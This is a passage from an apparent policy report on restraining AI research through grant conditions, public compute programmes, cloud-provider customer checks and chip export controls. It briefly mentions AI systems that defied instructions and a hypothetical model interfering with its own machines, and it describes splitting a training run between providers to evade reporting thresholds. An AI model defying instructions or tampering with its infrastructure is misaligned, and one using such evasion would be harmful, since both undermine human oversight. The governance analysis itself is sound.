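In 2022, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, two years to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. Under the U.S. Code's *Research ethics*, applicants may describe foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them, or assert that they see none. The NSF's director must consider the answers but decides how much weight to give them.

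The law therefore allows the NSF to refuse a dangerous AI project but does not require it to. In 2024, the NSF asked the public how it should carry out the law. Health Research, Inc.'s *NSF Policy Notice* (2026) reports that the agency postponed a new edition of its grant rules, planned for the 2026 financial year, because of a presidential order on grant oversight. NSF's *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1* amends the old edition to require grantees to share the data behind their publications, which helps other scientists check the results but does not restrain dangerous projects.

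Funders that ask about a project's effects may still hear only about its benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that applicants to the NSF, UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission had little incentive to mention harms, because the criteria stressed public benefit. Stanford reduces this problem by judging merit first and then asking specifically about risks.

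The NIH relies on its existing rules for AI projects. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Research* lists the policies that apply, which cover human subjects, medical privacy, data sharing and biosafety. The 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens encouraged universities to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design such a pathogen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

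### Public computing time

A grant may pay for a student's salary but not for enough chips to train a large model, so several governments give researchers time on public computers. In principle, this gives governments more control than a grant does, because the operator can stop a program while it is running.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers and teachers with federal and commercial computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

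The NAIRR Pilot's computing resources are small by commercial standards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation chips and many older chips. It also lists cloud services from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

Applicants must work in the United States for an eligible organisation. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, nonprofits, government laboratories, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. Reviewers consider how well the project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether it is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the team needs the computers, what experience the team has, and how well the application justifies the amount of computing time requested. Ethics and safety are not among the criteria, although one of the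 priorities is research on making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) warns applicants about common mistakes. Most are practical, such as failing to show the arithmetic behind a request, and none concerns ethics. Applicants must mention any export-controlled code, and a few facilities admit only certain nationalities.

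EqualAI's *The NAIRR Report* (2023) says that NAIRR's planners had recommended going further, by judging proposals partly on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with help from an ethics advisory board. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in March 2025, would require NAIRR to review applications for ethics and safety and to audit the research. It would also reserve a significant share of computing time for projects on these subjects, and bar people who work for certain foreign governments. The reserved share would let NAIRR favour safety research without deciding which other projects were too dangerous.

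**Britain.** The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 from Intel. The government has promised £1 billion to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Academics, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies can apply to use it. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* adds that projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country.

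The University of Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, has much more explicit powers than NAIRR's reviewers. Its *Access Terms* require users to work only on the project they described, answer questions about their use of the machine, and obey export controls and national security law. They also prohibit using the machine for "illegal or immoral purposes". The university can suspend users who appear to be breaking the terms, stop a running program to protect the university's legitimate interests, and close the account of anyone who commits a serious breach or poses a security risk.

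However, these terms barely cover dangerous models. Their examples of immoral purposes include fraud, violence and pornography, and may not cover a lawful experiment that could produce an uncontrollable AI. Users must also comply with the European Union's AI Act "where relevant", but the act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. The university could stop a project much more easily if the researchers had lied about its purpose than if they had openly described a dangerous purpose and won approval.

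**The European Union.** The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, allocates time on a network of supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Academics and companies can apply, and centres called AI Factories help start-ups and smaller firms use the machines. A project with an EU research grant must also meet that grant's ethics requirements, whichever computer it uses.

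There appears to be no public case of any of these three programmes refusing or withdrawing computing time because a project was unethical or unsafe. It may still have happened. NAIRR, for example, publishes the names of successful applicants, so an outsider would not learn of a refusal from its website. But if nobody has used these powers, we do not know how an operator would respond to a dangerous project that had followed all the rules.

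British and American users must also make their results openly available. This prevents companies from using public machines for secret commercial work and lets other scientists check the results. But publishing a method that critics consider dangerous could increase the risk by showing everyone how to use it.

### How public computers compare with a frontier training run

One British call, *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers allocations of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip working for an hour. The following calculation compares the larger allocation with the training of GPT-6 Astra:

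- Astra's training took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, by the estimate from Our World in Data.
- Assume that each British chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the rate used earlier for Astra's chips.
- There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the allocation provides 1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations.
- Astra's training therefore took 9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.6 × 10²⁴, or about 260 times as many.

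The assumed rate is about the maximum for an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, and real runs often achieve less than half of that. At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the allocation would be about 1/650 of Astra's training.

A project cannot receive more than the whole machine, so the next table shows how long each public system would need to match Astra if it did nothing else. The times assume that all the chips are equally fast and that nothing breaks down.

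| System | Chips | Time at 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's five H100-generation systems together | 1,360 | 22 years | 55 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5.5 years | 14 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 15 months | 3 years |

The American figure leaves out the Department of Energy's supercomputers, which are larger and have their own application process. Even so, a public operator would notice if someone tried to train a frontier model, because the project would occupy most of a national machine for a year or more and displace hundreds of other users.

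Smaller runs can still matter. Even at the slower rate, the British allocation would provide several times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is enough to develop a new training method that a company could then use at a much larger scale.

### Are the conditions worth having?

The best argument for conditions on public money is that they reach researchers early. Students use public grants and computers to learn to train models, and some later join frontier developers. Universities also produce methods that become important much later, as some of Geoffrey Hinton's did. A review at the proposal stage can still change what researchers build.

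The usual alternative is for AI conferences to review papers once the work is finished. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). By the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have already trained the model, and they can publish the paper elsewhere.

Paperwork is the most familiar objection. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* counts 31,720 ethics requirements across three EU grant schemes from 2016 to 2019, with a median of eight per proposal for European Research Council grants. One engineer told the Stanford interviewers that answering the panel had come to feel like "busy work". But no interviewees wanted the one-page statement shortened, and many asked for more guidance. The burden seems acceptable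 if most projects need only a page and the panel spends its time on the few that raise concerns. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* offers another modest model, a gender equality statement of up to 3,500 characters that two British research funds required.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. Anyone who can refuse money because of "risks to society" can also decide which risks count, and a new government may decide differently. President Trump's August 2025 order, which delayed the NSF's rules, requires agencies to have political appointees check that grants advance the president's priorities. When the NIH suspended tuberculosis studies that same year, it showed how far officials can stretch a broad definition of danger. Officials could use an AI rule written to stop models from escaping control to defund research on bias, or on anything else a government dislikes.

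Bernstein and colleagues suggest publishing the principles a panel uses and choosing members whom researchers respect. Both would help against a careless panel, though probably not against a government that wanted to replace it. Narrow criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would be safer, even if they let a few worrying projects through.

None of these conditions binds a company that trains models with its own money on commercial computers, and a frontier developer would not have applied for the grant. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers "are still free to pursue their research through other funding sources".

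## Cloud providers as a check on large training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend on public grants, but they rent almost all of their computers. A cloud provider could therefore interrupt their training, which no research council can do. The provider would have to notice that a worrying run was under way and be willing to lose one of its largest customers by stopping it.

### What a provider can see

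A cloud provider knows who signed the contract and who pays the bill. It also knows which chips the customer uses, how many, for how long, and how they are connected, since customers specify most of this when they order. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can estimate the size of a training run from these records without reading the customer's code or data.

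The connections between chips can help show whether a customer is training a model or serving one. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so the customer needs a single, tightly linked cluster. A company serving a finished model to the public can spread the work over many smaller groups of chips, and its usage rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to tell the two apart. This may be getting harder because in the later stages of training a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt is inference, the same process used to serve a finished model.

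Billing records do not show what data the customer is training on, whether it has run a particular safety test, or what it wants the model for. The provider can ask, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers are hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which hides the customer's data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, the same technology will let customers prove a single fact, such as which test they ran, without revealing anything else.

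A cloud provider could act on an objection to a training run's size much more easily than on an objection to its purpose. Nothing in a customer's bill would help the provider recognise the research on artificial consciousness that Metzinger wants to stop.

If a provider objects, it can refuse the order, limit the number of chips, suspend the account or report the customer to the authorities. Egan and Heim regard this flexibility as the main advantage of the cloud over chip sales.

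### From chip-hours to calculations

Providers usually charge by the GPU-hour. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 90 days, and each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

- The customer uses 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours.
- There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the chips work for about 1.56 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
- The run takes 1.56 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

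President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so this run would fall well below it. But the provider knows only how many hours the customer used the chips. It has to guess how efficiently they were used, and its estimate of the total calculations depends heavily on that guess.

| Assumed calculations a second per chip | Size of the 43.2 million chip-hour run | Chip-hours needed to reach 10²⁶ |
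|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁴ (a realistic rate at 16-bit precision) | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 69 million |
| 10¹⁵ (about the maximum at 16-bit precision) | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 28 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ (about the maximum at 8-bit precision) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 14 million |

To be sure of catching every run above the threshold, a provider would have to start its checks at 14 million chip-hours, which this customer would reach in 29 days. It would also end up checking many customers whose runs never came close to the threshold. Uncertainty about efficiency matters much less for the largest models. GPT-6 Astra used more than nine times the threshold, so any plausible estimate of efficiency would have placed it above the line.

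A customer could also split the 90-day run between two providers, saving the model halfway through and finishing with the second. Each provider would see only 21.6 million chip-hours. Even at the 16-bit maximum, that comes to 7.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, so neither would find a run above the threshold.

Total training compute has a deeper weakness as a measure of danger. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that it now explains less of what an AI system can do, because developers can improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason, better tools or specialised data. In one experiment they cite, a small open Qwen model that generated many answers and combined them performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. A threshold on training compute would miss such improvements. Most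 of the team work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where regulators set thresholds, but they want to keep controls on models and supplement them with governance of the cloud.

### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on banking rules. American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. Cloud providers had no comparable duty when the proposal appeared in 2023.

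The scheme would apply only to customers whose total compute use exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the level used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by common estimates, which only a handful of models had then reached. Astra's training took nearly 50 times as much. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to need regular review, with regulators lowering it if developers learned to do more with less compute, or raising it if society became better at handling the risks.

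For each customer near the threshold, the provider would have to:

- record the company's legal details, its directors and its ultimate owners, and check them against government registers;
- ask for a general description of what the computing is for;
- keep watching for changes, such as training by a customer who had said it would only run a finished model;
- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and cut off those the rules exclude.

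Most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign threats, such as links to a hostile country or money from an unclear source, but one is a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the current leading models. Every attempt at a much larger model would trigger this warning, including one by a famous American company with nothing to hide. A regulator could then ask about safety before the run began. The scheme itself would not require the developer to have a good answer, although Egan and Heim say that a government could later make access to compute depend on safe development practices.

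Between 1972 and 1985, regulators barely enforced the American law requiring banks to report large cash deposits, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers responded by splitting deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, which is called structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run between two cloud providers. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for frontier AI should cost far less, because it would involve a few large providers and a small number of customers.

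### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, set out a broader role for providers, divided into four parts. They compared providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, because the government cannot put an official at every gate.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the machines and the models on them | Prevents a thief from copying a model's parameters |
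| Record keeper | Keeps basic data on who uses how much computing | Helps investigators trace an incident to a developer |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and certain facts about their work | Confirms that a developer reported a run above a threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Refuses computing to a developer without a required licence |

Providers can secure the machines without judging the customer's research, and they already do much of this for commercial reasons. Record keeping uses data they already collect. Verification takes more work because the provider has to check what the customer says. Only the enforcer can stop a training run, and only when the developer has broken a rule.

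Heim and colleagues would also apply the same duties to a provider's internal customers, so that Google could not avoid a rule by classing training on its own computers as private use. That would close the legal gap, but one part of a company would have to report on another. The reports would probably need an outside auditor to be credible.

For a rule requiring cloud providers to report large training runs to work, other countries would have to adopt similar rules. Otherwise a developer could move its training to a provider in a country with no duty to report, as American stem cell scientists moved some of their work to foreign laboratories after 2001.

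### The rule proposed in January 2024

The United States came close to adopting a limited version of this check. Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report the training runs the order described. The rule would also have let the department restrict access for particular foreign customers or countries.

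President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, removing the basis for requiring developers to report training runs. Cloud providers' duty to identify foreign customers rested on an order from the last days of Trump's first term, but the Commerce Department did not turn it into a general requirement. A separate export-control rule on remote access to chips came in November 2026.

Even if fully implemented, the 2024 rule would not have affected OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the record keeping to domestic customers. Legislators can target a foreign intelligence service more easily than a large domestic employer, but the biggest training runs, and so most of the runs that worry AI's critics, take place in the United States.

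### Microsoft's call for a law

Microsoft has asked for know-your-customer rules since at least 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, said in written testimony to a Senate committee that AI developers should know "their customer, their cloud, and their content" (Smith, 2023). He renewed the call on 8 December 2026 in a blog post, *AI safety can't wait*, in which he pointed to AI systems that had defied instructions that year (Smith, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Smith wants Congress to pass legislation in the first half of 2027.

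The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), would require cloud providers to identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute", who ultimately controls that access, and whether later activity suggests evasion or serious misuse. Providers would also have to report suspicious activity to the government, according to *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Smith wants other countries to adopt the same rules.

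These duties would mostly catch customers who hide something. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) presents the proposal as part of American efforts to keep Chinese companies away from advanced computing. It adds that Smith sees screening as extra protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Cloud providers already know who runs OpenAI, for example, so screening alone would do little to restrain a developer that is open about its plans.

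Other parts of Microsoft's plan go much further. Smith would forbid private companies to let AI systems improve themselves with unlimited compute and without meaningful human oversight. He also asked lawmakers to consider limiting how much compute private companies use at the frontier. On television the same day, he suggested that by 2029 or 2030 some of that compute might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like Microsoft. The white paper proposes giving governments legal authority in advance, first to demand more information or testing and then, if necessary, to restrict access to computing power.

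Microsoft's position is partly self-interested. If it screened customers more strictly than its competitors, it would lose some to Amazon or Google, whereas a law would bind all three. The limit on frontier compute is harder to explain this way, because Microsoft earns a great deal by selling compute to frontier developers. But it also trains its own models, and a cap might hurt the leading developers more than it hurt Microsoft.

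Microsoft asked for a law even though it could already write a limit on training into its own contracts, at least for new customers. It wants the government to decide what is too dangerous.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft had already shown that a provider can withdraw service over a contested use. In August 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

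Some Microsoft workers, organized as No Azure for Apartheid, had spent more than a year demanding that the company end its Israeli military contracts. After the report, protesters camped at the company's headquarters, and a few got into Smith's office. Microsoft fired several employees over the protests. Some shareholders also asked the company to examine how customers used its products in the war.

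An earlier review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, though the company admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Microsoft hired outside lawyers for the second review. It said it did not read the unit's files, because its privacy commitments forbade that. The reviewers looked at the company's business records, including accounts and emails, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, such as the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

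On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept its other contracts with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The case resembles the NIH's suspension of the Pennsylvania baboon laboratory. In both cases, outsiders obtained evidence that the institution had missed, protesters occupied offices, and the provider acted on a breach of its existing rules without accepting the protesters' whole case. But the effect was weaker here. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

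Other providers have faced similar demands. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later. Google and Amazon kept a joint cloud contract with the Israeli government despite years of staff protests, and Google dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins at its offices.

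All of these disputes were about what a customer did with ordinary storage, hosting or finished software. No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a training run because it thought the resulting model would be unsafe. A provider might have turned down a customer during negotiations, and neither side would have had much reason to announce it. But frontier developers have trained many increasingly large models on rented machines, and a public suspension of any of those training runs would have been major news.

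One reason may be that safety concerns about training rarely produce evidence like the phone recordings. Before a run finishes, these concerns rest on a forecast of what the model might do, because there is no victim and often no clear breach of contract. The government's advisers on virus research had the same difficulty judging experiments before anyone had done them.

### Why a provider might look away

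Providers earn money from the training they would have to stop. *AI won't become a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) notes that OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would lose revenue, leave expensive machines idle and damage a company in which it owns a large stake. Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic, as both investors and suppliers. By contrast, a public agency that ends a grant keeps the money and can spend it on something else.

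Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents computers to Anthropic and trains Gemini, a direct rival to Claude. SpaceX rents spare capacity to both companies and trains its own models. If Google suspended one of Anthropic's training runs on safety grounds, few people would believe that safety was the only reason, even if the run were dangerous, and Anthropic might well sue.

A cloud provider that invests in a customer has a reason to overlook the risks of that customer's work, while one that competes with the customer has a reason to exaggerate them. Several companies are both investors and competitors, so an outsider would struggle to interpret either their silence or their objections.

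Large developers have also reduced their dependence on any single provider. Anthropic buys computing power from at least six. OpenAI once relied almost entirely on Microsoft, but Microsoft gave up its right to the first offer on OpenAI's new computing contracts in the 2025 agreement that included the $250 billion purchase. A developer with several suppliers can move some of its work if one objects.

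Moving a frontier run to another provider would still be slow, because few providers have enough idle chips and the developer might have to rewrite its software for a different kind of chip. A suspension could therefore delay the run by weeks or months. That would be valuable if the provider had spotted an immediate danger, such as a model interfering with the machines it was running on, but much less useful against research that critics think should never happen.

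Two or three providers acting together could do much more, but in the United States an agreement between competitors not to serve a customer may break antitrust law. Even sharing information about suspicious customers is legally risky, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on how providers can do it. A legal requirement to refuse certain runs would largely remove this problem. Providers would also no longer fear losing the business to a less scrupulous competitor.

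### Privacy and competition

Customers have good reasons to keep a provider from inspecting their files. A training run contains trade secrets and sometimes personal data, and many companies would leave a cloud that looked at them. Egan and Heim compare the problem to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over access to a locked iPhone. They try to avoid such a conflict by relying on information the provider already has.

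Checks by cloud providers work well for finding out who is training a large model, but not for finding out whether the model is dangerous. Legislators would have to give providers much more access to judge that, which would make the privacy objection far stronger. It would be better for the provider to report the size of the run and for a government body, bound by confidentiality, to question the developer directly.

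Foreign customers might also distrust an American provider that reports to Washington. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds partly because it would encourage China to concentrate on building its own capacity and leave the United States knowing less about it.

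Competition authorities in the United States and Britain had begun looking at the close ties between cloud companies and AI developers before either government adopted any such rule. Mandatory checks would give providers a formal reason to ask customers, some of them rivals, about future training plans. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Small start-ups would be exempt, but Anthropic would not, since its runs would always exceed that threshold. A rule could help by requiring the provider to keep compliance staff separate from the team that builds its own models.

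### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic's suppliers

In February 2026, the US government came close to using Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers against it in a dispute unrelated to dangerous training. Anthropic sold Claude to the military but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, says that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused the day before.

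Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and the firms they work with from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

The last part threatened Anthropic's ability to train models. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon, and if they had to choose between it and Anthropic, Anthropic could lose the machines it used to train and run Claude. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the order "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude", as Defense One (2026) reported.

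Lawyers quickly doubted that Hegseth had this power. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a guide by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, explains that the statute covers only risks in products and services bound for the Pentagon. The formal notice that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than the power Hegseth had claimed. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, but the defence contractor Lockheed Martin chose to look for other AI suppliers.

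Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, including the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. She said the measures could "cripple" the company, Newsday reported. In August, she ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

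On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and in late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree to one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

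The Pentagon had a fair argument for refusing to buy software with restrictions it disliked, because a customer may choose another supplier. OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours. Cutting Anthropic off from cloud computing is much harder to defend on those grounds, because the machines that train Claude for civilian customers pose no obvious risk to military systems.

Anthropic kept its cloud suppliers, so the effects of a real cutoff remain unknown, but the episode shows that government officials might order one. Hegseth's threat could have worked if Amazon and Google valued their Pentagon contracts more than Anthropic's business, even if they didn't share his view of the company. A law that let officials restrict computing power, as Microsoft proposes, would give them a more reliable form of the same threat. To help keep officials from using that power against a company for refusing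 to remove its safeguards, Congress could limit it to specified risks from training and give developers a quick appeal to a court.

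## Restricting the supply of AI chips

Anthropic kept its cloud suppliers, but American export controls have cut Chinese developers off from many of the chips they want. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, whose developers are well funded and have government support. This is by far the largest attempt to restrain AI by restricting supply. The controls target a country and don't restrict the same research in California, so they provide little evidence about how to stop a particular kind of research. They do show how well a government can withhold computing power, and how a chip company behaves when its own sales are at stake.

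### A supply chain with few alternatives

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print much finer lines in a single exposure than the previous generation can. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory.

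The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. No other company supplies these machines, whereas an American stem cell scientist who lost federal support after 2001 could try a state agency, a foundation or a wealthy donor. Chinese manufacturers can partly make up for this with older equipment by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

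### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. It compares the chip's performance with the limits in the regulations.
2. It finds out where the chip is going, who will use it, who owns that user and, under some rules, what the chip is for.
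3. If the answers trigger a licence requirement, it applies to BIS and waits.
4. BIS judges the application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that it will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.
5. BIS may attach conditions to the licence. A company that breaks them, or ships without a licence, risks fines and criminal charges.

The rules also apply to many chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control an item made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses such technology or equipment, so BIS can forbid TSMC in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order.

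Some requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under these regulations, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is how many trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips fairly even when their makers quote speeds at different precisions.

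### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China because their connections were slower, although they kept most of their computing power. A year later, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with other limits. STR Trade's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as an effort to close loopholes while keeping the China-wide licence requirement. BIS updated the controls on chip-making equipment and blacklisted more companies at the same time, as National Law Review explains. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

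The Biden administration issued more rules in its last weeks, on chips, manufacturing equipment and AI itself, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of "closed" model weights, the parameters that a model's developer does not publish. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

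Since then the US has both tightened and loosened the controls. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies owned by listed firms. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* recounts that BIS suspended the rule in November, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping and China suspended its own restrictions on rare earths and magnets. Reuters' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026) reports that in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory.

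In January 2026, BIS moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review of licences to export chips such as the H200 to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP that put a chip under the strictest controls in 2023. To qualify, sellers had to have the chips tested by a laboratory in the United States and ship no more than half as many to China as they sold to American users, as JD Supra reports. Buyers also had to screen their own customers so that no banned organisation could use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

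The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left doubt about whether sellers still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that they do, wherever the subsidiary operates, under a requirement dating from 2023 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). "D:5" is the regulations' name for a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China.

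A critic of AI research could find this history somewhat encouraging, because BIS noticed how companies were getting around its rules and kept amending them. But the government also relaxed restrictions when it wanted something else from China, such as magnets. A ban justified by the danger of the research would be hard to defend if officials were willing to trade it away for such concessions.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

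For most of this period, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could legally rent one abroad. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no controlled item. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers who could not import the hardware.

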